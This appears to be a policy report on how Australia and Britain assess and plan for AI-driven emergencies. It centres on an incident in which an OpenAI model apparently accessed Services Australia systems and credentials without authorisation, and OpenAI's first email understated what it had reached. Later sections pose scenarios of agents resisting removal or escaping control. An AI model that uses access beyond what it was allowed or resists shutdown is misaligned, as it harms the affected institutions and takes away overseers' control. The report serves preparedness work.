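The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident after 92 days, and OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83. For an incident like this one, requiring AI companies to report quickly would save far more time than speeding up emails between officials. The nine days the government took would matter much more in an ongoing emergency, such as a faulty model update.

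The first description of the incident was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys to a system. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI listed credentials in a public statement among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. An official who had judged the severity from the email alone would have underestimated it.

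In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. Albanese said Australia learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

Auditors had already found in 2024 that Services Australia had no policy for managing security incidents and no timeline for escalating a response, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*. It did have an incident response plan. The agency may have fixed these problems since then, but news of an unprecedented incident still took nine days to reach the people who coordinate cyber security for the whole government.

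The known harm was small. Albanese called the incident "minor" for personal privacy but insisted that it was serious. It would hardly register on the British scale for deaths and losses. It is therefore much better evidence of how Australia receives a warning than of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### What the rapid review found

The government asked PM&C to lead a rapid review. Under its *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, PM&C was to assess whether existing laws, responsibilities and information sharing were suitable for a cyber incident involving AI. It worked with the cyber security agencies, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia itself.

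PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that incident processes were well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity, but not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents like this one. Officials weren't sure whether the incident was new, or how new, so they didn't consider its wider implications early enough.

The documents show how this could happen. OpenAI emailed a description of a security weakness to an inbox for such reports. The cyber team confirmed that the weakness was real and began fixing it, which was the right response to a security weakness. An AI model had found and used the weakness without being told to, which made little difference to the repair but mattered a great deal to ministers.

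PM&C also found that AI will change the likelihood, severity and consequences of many types of hazard. It concluded that the agencies that lead responses to incidents need to reassess their risks, coordination and plans. The British government asks its risk owners for a similar reassessment, but they express the result as a score that can be compared with the scores of other risks. Australian agencies have no published scale for scoring risks in this way.

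#### The recommendations

On 10 November 2026 the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It did not release the findings that day, but PM&C has since published the review. Under the recommendation most directly relevant to crisis planning, each agency responsible for a national crisis plan should consider how AI could affect the hazards its plan covers, then report its findings and proposed changes by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

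That left about seven weeks, enough for an agency to list the ways AI might worsen a power cut or a disease outbreak, and to notice that a plan relied on an AI system nobody had thought about. The agency would struggle to survey its sector's suppliers, run an exercise or consult the states, which would lead much of the response.

Other recommendations aim to get warnings sooner. The government is to "consider" making companies report AI safety incidents within set times. These incidents include misaligned behaviour, where an AI system pursues something its developer or user didn't intend. The government is also to explore legal protections for people and companies that report incidents and near misses. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) adds that officials will examine a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to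 prevent harm by their models.

None of this creates a duty yet, but the government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. The obligations it is considering include rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation of models. Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. He did not directly say whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

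### What a minister still couldn't compare

Suppose the energy agency writes that AI makes a major power cut "somewhat more likely", and the health agency writes that AI "significantly" increases the danger of an engineered disease. A minister can't tell from these words which increase is larger. If the first agency meant a rise from 4% to 20% over five years and the second a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, the weaker wording would describe a much larger increase. A common scale makes each agency state how large an increase it means, though the estimates may still be wrong.

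General-purpose AI also has no agency responsible for it before an emergency. The energy agency can ask what happens if a model fails at a power company, but it has no reason to ask whether the failure would affect a hospital at the same time. During the Services Australia incident, Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and PM&C all had something to contribute, but that did not mean any of them had written the scenario in advance.

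Without a shared estimate of each risk, ministers also have no baseline for spending. Suppose A$100 million could pay for either better flood protection or a team that responds to AI incidents. Over the next five years, a flood has a 20% chance of killing 60 people, and an AI failure has a 5% chance of killing 400. The expected deaths are 12 from the flood and 20 from the AI failure. If either project would halve the deaths from its risk, the AI team would save more lives on average. If the chance of the AI failure were 1% instead, flood protection would save three times as many lives as the AI team. These numbers are invented, and real decisions involve more than deaths, but a minister without estimates for either risk will probably fund whichever one was in the news most recently.

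### Why British scores don't fit Australia

Australia has no scores of its own, so the 64-expert survey of AI threats used the British register, which is public, detailed and written for a similar kind of government. The survey did not compare like with like, but even if it had, British scores would apply poorly to Australia because they describe harm to Britain.

#### People and money

Britain has about two and a half times as many people as Australia. The survey kept the British thresholds for deaths and appears to have converted those for money at about two Australian dollars to the pound. The same score therefore stands for a heavier blow in Australia:

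| | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 69 million | about 28 million |
| Deaths at the start of the top band | just over 1,000 | just over 1,000 |
| As a share of the population | about 1 in 69,000 | about 1 in 28,000 |
| Losses at the start of the top band | about £10 billion | A$20 billion |
| As a share of a year's economic output | about 0.3% | about 0.7% |

Officials could correct for this by lowering the thresholds so that the top band for deaths starts at about 400 in Australia. This would suit a government that wants to know how much an event would strain its hospitals and budget. They could instead keep the thresholds and treat a death as equally serious in both countries, which makes international comparisons easier.

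The scenario also has to change. If a digital failure would kill 1,100 people in Britain by delaying emergency care everywhere, a version scaled to Australia's population would kill about 450, which lowers the score for deaths from 5 to 4. The death toll from an explosion at one industrial site wouldn't shrink in this way, because the number of people nearby doesn't depend on the country's population, so officials can't convert the whole register with a single ratio.

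#### Geography and timing

Some British scenarios have no close Australian equivalent. Snow, for example, is a national emergency in Britain but not in most of Australia. A national power outage is another example, because Australia's eastern and southern states share an electricity market, while Western Australia and the Northern Territory have separate grids. A cascading failure in Sydney or Melbourne couldn't spread to Perth through the power lines, but Australia's distances could make help slower to arrive. An Australian assessor would have to write a different scenario with a different probability.

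The local time when a failure happens can matter as much as distance. CrowdStrike released its faulty update on a Friday in July 2024, just after 5am in London but just after 2pm in Sydney, where office computers were switched on.

The British scenario of a faulty model update has the same problem. At 02:00 on a Monday in January, most British offices are closed and the main seasonal danger is cold. In Sydney it would be 13:00, in the middle of the bushfire season and possibly during a heatwave. Banks would notice the refused payments immediately, and the ambulance service might already be busy. An estimate of British deaths would therefore be of very little use for estimating Australian deaths from the same fault.

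#### Exposure

Australia may also depend on different suppliers, or use AI for different tasks. An Australian assessor could reasonably borrow a British estimate of the chance that a supplier releases a faulty model, because that chance is the same for every country that uses the model. To estimate the chance that the fault then stops essential services, the assessor would need to ask Australian operators, because it depends on who uses the model and whether they can work without it.

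The British method is far easier to reuse than the British scores. Australian officials could adopt the likelihood bands, the seven kinds of harm and the practice of having outside experts challenge each entry, then fill in their own numbers. They would also avoid copying a weakness in the British assessment, which has no plotted entry for an AI failure.

### The case for an Australian assessment

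Good Ancestors, the charity that ran the expert survey, wants the government to carry out an all-hazards national assessment and write a crisis plan for AI. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a set of recommendations on Australian cyber security laws, similarly recommends an assessment that considers future risks from AI. It also proposes explicitly treating AI systems and models as critical data assets, and listing "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires in the law's explanatory notes. Australia has since established an AI Safety Institute, which was another of the proposals.

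An assessment would help the government decide how much to prepare for AI compared with other dangers, and would make officials describe a failure that crosses several sectors. A crisis plan would specify who acts. Adding AI to PM&C's list of hazards would bring a lead minister and a coordinating agency, so someone would be responsible for writing the plan.

The government could write a basic AI crisis plan without waiting for the assessment. The Services Australia timeline suggests much of what the plan should contain. AI companies need a government contact who answers at night. Staff who receive reports need to know which ones to pass to the Cyber Security Coordinator and the Prime Minister's office, and how soon. Someone has to be able to ask the developer whether the model is still running and what else it has reached. These steps would be worthwhile whether the yearly chance of a major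 incident was 1% or 10%.

A country needs the assessment once its plan gets expensive. A 24-hour telephone line is cheap, but backup control rooms, training for manual operation and a permanent response team cost much more. A timeline of one small incident doesn't give ministers enough information to decide how many of these to fund.

Officials may discount Good Ancestors' view of the danger because it campaigns for stronger AI laws, but the case for an assessment doesn't depend on that view. If AI risks turned out to be smaller than the charity's experts expect, a fair comparison would show that, and the government could spend the money on floods instead. Work by ANAO and a 2023 review by PM&C, neither of which was about AI, had also found weaknesses in how Australia connects its risk assessments to its crisis planning.

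### The case for relying on existing arrangements

The opposing view is that Australia already has what it needs. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), tabled in April, said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. The people who regulate electricity know which control systems could fail and how engineers would restore them, and a central team writing a national assessment would have to get that knowledge from them anyway. Those who regulate hospitals, banks and water have similar knowledge of their own sectors, and much of the expertise is in the states.

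The existing framework is also more flexible than its list of 14 hazards suggests. PM&C and NEMA can appoint a coordinating agency for an unforeseen hazard, and common-consequence planning would work for most AI failures. Officials have used earlier versions of the framework for a pandemic, floods, cyclones and large data breaches.

Australian agencies could start fixing exposed government systems now, without waiting for a national risk assessment. Britain took two years to publish its four-page entry on AI as a chronic risk. If Australian agencies waited for a similar process, they could lose the momentum that the June incident created.

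Plotting a risk as a single dot on a chart can also give a false impression of precision. The Australian survey's estimate for loss of control could put the worst case anywhere from 1 to 4 on the British likelihood scale. Ministers looking at the chart may forget how uncertain the estimate was and cut funding for a risk because its likelihood score is one point too low.

These are good arguments against delaying other work until an assessment is ready, but less convincing ones for having no assessment at all. Sector regulators can see their own equipment, but the most worrying AI failures involve a supplier that several sectors share. Even in the Services Australia incident, which fell within a single agency, the arrangements for malicious attacks didn't get the news to the right people quickly. The federal government also changed its position during 2026, from emphasising existing laws in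 April to planning new laws and a new regulator by November.

Officials can fairly easily avoid false precision by publishing a range. Even if the range were as wide as a 1–25% chance of a failure over five years, ministers would learn that the risk isn't negligible and that more research could change their decision. Officials could also start with impact alone, since it is easier to estimate what ten days without a shared AI model would do to Australian hospitals than how likely such an outage is. Without these estimates, ministers would still have to guess at the risks when they divide the budget.

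### What each substitute can tell a minister

| Substitute | What it can tell a minister | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Another country's scores | How a similar government weighs a digital outage against a pandemic or a flood | How likely or harmful the same event would be at home |
| Reviews of single sectors or hazards | Which equipment, suppliers and staff a sector depends on | Whether one sector's AI risk is larger than another's, and what happens if several fail together |
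| Expert surveys | Which threats specialists expect, and how much they disagree | The chance of a specific emergency, unless the survey describes one |
| Reviews after incidents | Where a warning got stuck, and who lacked information or authority | How likely a worse incident is |

Australia has useful material of the second kind. The 2025 National Climate Risk Assessment examines how a warming climate could harm the country, and the Department of Home Affairs publishes a yearly review of risks to critical infrastructure. Analysts could combine the two to study a heatwave that overheats a data centre while hospitals are full. Climate scientists can estimate how often such heat will occur, and infrastructure specialists can find out which services use the data centre. But someone still has to bring the two groups together, add what the hospitals would do if their AI model stopped, and estimate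 the total harm. The experts on each part have no particular reason to take on that work.

Expert surveys are quick and can cover threats that have never happened. The Australian survey would be much more useful to a minister if its organisers repeated it with a single written scenario instead of five broad threats. Disagreement among the experts would also be easier to interpret, because they would all be judging the same event.

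Reviews after incidents provide the firmest evidence, because investigators can check emails and logs. The rapid review and the documents tabled in Parliament revealed a nine-day delay that no survey would have found. But investigators can study only the incidents that someone discovers, and OpenAI found this one by searching old records. Their recommendations may also prepare a country only for a similar incident. For example, a better system for reporting break-ins by AI agents would do little during a faulty model update, which involves no break-in and which the supplier may not yet have noticed.

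PM&C could use the reports due at the end of 2026 to combine these methods cheaply. It could send every agency with a national crisis plan the same scenario, such as a widely used AI model that starts to give wrong answers at 1pm on a Monday in January, during a heatwave. Each agency would estimate deaths, losses and recovery time in its own area, using the same bands and giving a range for each estimate. PM&C could add up the harm, check whether any agencies were counting on the same staff or generators, and ask a small panel of experts and operators how likely the scenario is. The result would cover only one event, but it would give a minister an Australian estimate to compare with an equally detailed one for a flood. If each agency chooses its own format, someone will have to collect the numbers again before anyone can compare them.

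## Does putting a risk on the register improve preparedness?

An entry on a risk register improves preparedness only when someone turns it into trained staff, equipment and plans that work. A pandemic headed the UK's list of civil emergencies for about 15 years before Covid-19. In that time officials wrote a strategy, ran exercises and set up a board to act on the results. They still weren't ready, because they had planned for a different disease and left much of the follow-up unfinished. After adding AI to a register, officials could likewise plan for the wrong kind of failure or leave the follow-up unfinished.

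### What an entry is meant to trigger

When a risk joins the register, a government department should take charge of it and write a response plan. National and local bodies should then rehearse the plan, and ministers should decide whether it needs more money. UK law requires only part of this:

| Step | Who does it | Legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| National response plan | Lead department | No, established practice |
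| Local risk assessment and plans | Emergency services, councils, health bodies | Yes |
| Local exercises | The same local bodies | Yes |
| National exercises | Cabinet Office and departments | No, established practice |
| Extra money | Ministers | No |

The local duties come from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and its regulations. They cover events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, whether or not the national register lists them. An AI failure that cut off a city's water would qualify. But local planners take many of their scenarios from the national assessment, so they can easily miss a risk it leaves out.

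Central government relies mostly on convention. In its July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, the Cabinet Office calls the lead-department model "an established way of working". The government is reviewing the Act and expects to report in March 2027, so it could still turn some of these conventions into legal duties.

An entry can affect preparedness even without its own plan. Officials turn the worst-case scenarios into national planning assumptions, then check 23 response capabilities against them. An AI scenario would raise the standard that planners have to meet if it left more hospitals without working computers than any existing scenario, but not if it affected fewer. Under the 2019 method, the UK government considered how adding a proposed risk would affect contingency planning.

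A high risk score does not automatically bring funding. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) argued that governments have little incentive to spend on disasters that may never happen, even though preventing one costs much less than responding to it.

### What went wrong with the pandemic entry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) quotes a briefing that Matt Hancock received on his first day as health secretary in 2018. The briefing stated "We have contingency plans" and described pandemic influenza as the government's highest risk, with a 3% chance each year and 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case.

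Those plans depended on a single pandemic scenario. In the 2019 assessment's scenarios, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people, while an outbreak of any other new disease would kill 200. Officials had no scenario between those figures. Covid-19's toll was between them, at more than 225,000 deaths in the UK by June 2023.

The health department had based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Its scientific advisers considered an outbreak of that kind probable, but warned that they couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The department still used SARS as its only model, so the size of that outbreak limited its planning.

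Officials also planned to manage the deaths rather than prevent them. In the 2011 influenza strategy, they assumed that the country almost certainly couldn't contain a new virus, and aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Because they expected the disease to spread, they did not build large-scale testing, contact tracing or quarantine. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, though he also thought it sensible to have a plan for when prevention fails.

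#### Exercises without follow-up

The exercises did reveal some of these weaknesses. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Participants discussed quarantine and South Korea's experience with MERS the year before, and the exercise produced 12 actions. The health department never assigned these actions to anyone. It partly completed some, but it didn't produce the intended briefing on South Korea or the quarantine plan.

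Eight months later, Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic over three days with more than 950 participants. It showed that the UK's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government created a board to fix the problems, and Hancock told the Inquiry that this had reassured him. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018. It met once in November 2019 and then on 23 January 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading.

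Few local responders knew about any of this. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, first heard of Exercise Alice in 2022, through the Inquiry.

#### Did the entry do any good?

We can't know how Britain would have coped without the entry. Influenza was and still is the most predictable pandemic threat, so officials had good reason to prepare for it. Hallett also accepts that no one could reasonably have expected the UK to be fully ready for an unknown disease on this scale.

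South Korea and Taiwan did much better, however. After MERS and SARS, both had learned to expand testing quickly and isolate people who might be infectious, and they did so early in 2020. They seem to have learned more from their own outbreaks than Britain did from a high score on its risk register. Governments can't count on learning about AI this way, because the first serious failure may be the one they needed to prepare for.

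After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, UK health officials created a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, with specialist treatment centres and contact tracing. Hallett considers the programme a success for small outbreaks. But the four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total, and nobody had planned how to expand the system for a pandemic.

### What the inquiries recommended and what has changed

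The House of Lords committee took evidence on risks beyond pandemics, including AI. It found that the government kept too much secret, failed to account for risks that trigger one another, and gave too little weight to unlikely but severe events. It called for an annual audit of risk plans and more emphasis on general resilience, since nobody can forecast every disaster. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) said that ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report, which did not commit them to its details.

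Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024. All four UK governments had replied by the following January, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. The UK government has since set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience, and the Cabinet Office's progress report gives a mixed picture of the other changes:

| What Hallett recommended | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole system | The government has kept it |
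| Assess several scenarios for each risk | A review of the method is considering this, with changes from 2027 |
| Hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Exercise Pegasus was the largest so far |
| Publish findings within three months of an exercise | The Pegasus report is due in winter 2026 |
| Have outside "red teams" challenge plans | A new government team has challenged the assessment of response capabilities |
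| Create an independent body, by law, to advise on preparedness | The Cabinet Office has tested panels of outside experts |

The government has made progress. It now updates the classified assessment on a rolling basis, and its pandemic scenario covers all five routes of transmission. It also used early findings from the Pegasus exercise in a strategy published in March 2026, but the full report will come out at least eight months after the exercise.

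Changing the method is taking even longer. In September 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended using several scenarios for each risk, and the government doesn't expect to introduce changes from its current review until 2027. Since that recommendation, AI agents have gone from research projects to systems that can break into companies.

### Applying the lessons to AI

#### Several scenarios

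The register's new entry for a digital resilience failure draws on the CrowdStrike outage, much as the smaller disease scenario drew on SARS. CrowdStrike is a useful precedent, but engineers knew what had gone wrong within hours, and the faulty software did nothing to stop them from removing it. If planners treat that outage as the worst case, they may be unprepared for an AI model that gives wrong answers for a day before anyone notices, or for an agent that comes back after a hospital removes it.

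Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat before Covid-19, told the Inquiry that her team lacked the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. Officials could reduce the work by writing one AI scenario and changing one feature at a time. They might begin with a model that goes offline for two days, then ask what would happen if it stayed online with a fault, if three more sectors used it, or if it resisted removal. Most of the information about hospitals and water companies would stay the same from one version to the next.

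#### Prevention

Planners can use a worst-case scenario that ignores preventive measures to estimate how many casualties to expect, but not to identify which measures would reduce that number. Hallett recommends also starting with what a country can do and using that to assess how large its risk is.

For example, the faulty model update in the illustrative scenario caused 150 deaths and cost £3 billion because the supplier sent it to every customer at once. If the supplier had found the fault after sending the update to only 5% of customers, and the harm had fallen in proportion, there would have been about eight deaths and a cost of £150 million. The score for deaths would drop from 3 to 1, and for economic cost from 4 to 3. An assessor who recorded both versions would show ministers how much a staged release would reduce the harm.

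The government can't assume that suppliers will take precautions. According to Whittaker, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned in 2025 that existing safeguards relied heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies. A register entry should therefore list which preventive measures are required by law and which are voluntary.

#### Challenge from outsiders

Hallett found that groupthink often weakened the advice ministers received, and that advisers lacked the freedom to disagree. A panel for an AI entry would need people who understand the models, but many of them work for AI companies or campaign for stricter laws. The panel should also include sceptics, and engineers and hospital managers who know what stops working when computer systems fail.

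Outsiders could also check how much weight officials give to likelihood. The Royal Academy of Engineering advised against prioritising risks mainly by likelihood, because assessors often can't estimate it with confidence, and Hallett agreed. Their advice suits AI, where estimates vary widely. But a government that ignored likelihood altogether would have no reason to prepare for a power cut before an asteroid strike. A sensible compromise is to use likelihood to exclude scenarios that aren't credible, then prioritise the rest mainly by their impact and the gaps in the country's defences.

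### How often should officials review an AI entry?

Reviews became less frequent in the years before Covid-19. Officials revised the classified assessment of domestic emergencies every year from 2006 to 2014, but the next editions came out in 2016, 2019 and 2022. The 2020 and 2023 editions of the public register each came out three years after the previous one.

That is a long time in AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. If that rate continued, the growth between reviews would be:

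| Time between reviews | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | 100 times |
| 3 years | 1,000 times |

The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A tenfold increase would raise that to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Even a yearly review could therefore start with outdated assumptions about agents.

The chance of a disaster doesn't necessarily grow tenfold each year, because it depends on more than what models can do, which is what METR measures. It also depends on how many hospitals and utilities use the models, what access the models have and how well defenders respond. Some of these factors change slowly. A water company, for example, may keep the same control system for a decade.

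Different parts of an entry therefore need to be reviewed at different intervals. Officials could check AI capabilities and incident reports every three months, survey operators once a year and run a large exercise every three years. They could also agree in advance on events that would trigger an immediate review, such as an AI agent continuing to run for several days on computers its developer can't access. The quarterly check could be short, and officials could rescore the risk in full only if the findings had changed.

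Rolling updates make this possible for the classified assessment, but the government covers AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis, and the next edition may not appear until 2029.

### What preparation for AI emergencies exists?

The UK government has started building a team or system for incidents involving AI agents. Outside experts have proposed emergency powers, rapid incident reporting and technical tools for shutting models down. These measures would help during an emergency, but officials would still need to practise using them together.

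Officials can at least start from shared assumptions about how AI might develop. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, written with the science department and the AI Security Institute, provides scenarios for testing policies, five in all (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). The office wants departments to use them as a common baseline. But the scenarios describe possible futures for AI rather than particular emergencies, so risk owners would still have to work out what could fail in each one.

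Preparing for AI disruption has also become a mainstream concern among people who study government. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (December 2026) advised Andy Burnham's government on handling the risks of AI.

#### Has a national exercise used an AI failure?

The Cabinet Office names no exercise based on an AI failure in its report on the year to June 2026, though it may have held smaller or classified ones. Its checks on local resilience forums cover cyber attacks and the loss of telecoms, electricity and water, which would all matter in an AI emergency. Those checks don't necessarily test whether anyone could trace a fault to a shared model or get the model switched off.

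The next large opportunity is in 2027, when, according to Defence Online, ministers and hundreds of officials will take part in Operation Albiston Shadow, the UK's largest home defence exercise in decades. Over several days, it will test the response to hybrid attacks, which can combine methods such as cyber attacks, sabotage and disinformation. The government is also revising its "War Books", the classified plans for direct threats to the country, last updated in 2004.

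The announcement doesn't mention an AI failure, though a hybrid attack could easily involve AI. An exercise built around a hostile state would also be a poor test of an accident, because the participants would expect to find an attacker. To address this, the organisers could add a faulty AI model on the second day. Hospitals would start getting wrong answers, and ministers would have to decide whether to order the model shut down before anyone knew if the cause was sabotage or a bad update. This would test the decision most likely to cause trouble in a real AI emergency, at little extra cost.

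Exercise organisers should give every resulting action an owner and a deadline, and share the findings with the local bodies that would need them. Exercise Alice identified quarantine as a problem four years before Covid-19, but the finding did almost no good because nobody had the job of solving it.

### The costs of listing an AI failure

#### Public alarm

Publishing an AI entry could frighten people, especially if newspapers reported the worst case as a forecast. Hallett warns that repeated false alarms make people cynical and weaken their trust in later warnings. This is a particular danger for AI, because confident predictions of disaster by a certain date may turn out to be wrong.

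Listing a risk on a public register is different from warning that it is about to happen. The UK has published a register that includes pandemics since 2008, and the listing itself did not tell people to stay indoors. An AI entry could describe a ten-day disruption, explain that it is a planning scenario, and advise people to keep some cash and bottled water. This would be less frightening than an unexplained reference to "loss of control" in a ministerial answer.

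#### Help for attackers

A detailed scenario might show a hostile state which supplier to attack. Officials should keep maps of shared suppliers and unfixed weaknesses secret. But the public register already describes attacks in general terms and groups the most sensitive ones together, and an AI entry could do the same. Much of a scenario about an accidental fault would be of little use to an attacker.

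Secrecy can also harm preparedness. The House of Lords committee found that councils, volunteers and businesses struggled to get the information they needed to prepare. It thought that fear of criticism could lead officials to keep more secret than necessary. A hospital will be an easier target if it doesn't know it should prepare for the loss of an AI model.

#### Less attention for other disasters

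Every new entry takes up the time of people who also plan for floods and heatwaves. The health department has already paused its research into quarantine in East Asia when it prioritised its workload. Adding an AI scenario without adding staff could lead to similar cuts elsewhere.

Officials can limit this cost by starting with measures that help in many emergencies, such as paper records and backup communications. They should fund measures specific to AI failures only when the evidence supports them.

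Another reason to write more than one AI scenario is that a single scenario could draw attention away from others. Planners had good reason to prioritise influenza, but as a result they gave too little attention to other pandemics. Similarly, a dramatic entry about an agent that nobody can stop might distract from a more ordinary scenario, such as a faulty update at a common supplier.

#### False reassurance

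The most serious drawback of listing a risk is that people may think the government has dealt with it. Even during the pandemic, the head of the emergency planning secretariat told the Lords committee that other governments saw the UK's assessment as a gold standard, according to Parallel Parliament (2023). Between 2008 and 2019, the UK's risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan but received only interim documents from individual health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

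Governments could guard against false reassurance by publishing evidence of readiness beside each risk score. For an AI failure, this could include the date of the last exercise (or "never" if there hasn't been one), how many of the resulting actions remain unfinished, and whether anyone has the legal power to switch off a faulty model. Leaving AI off the register wouldn't solve the problem, since ministers can also find reassurance in a specialist AI register or a newly announced response team.
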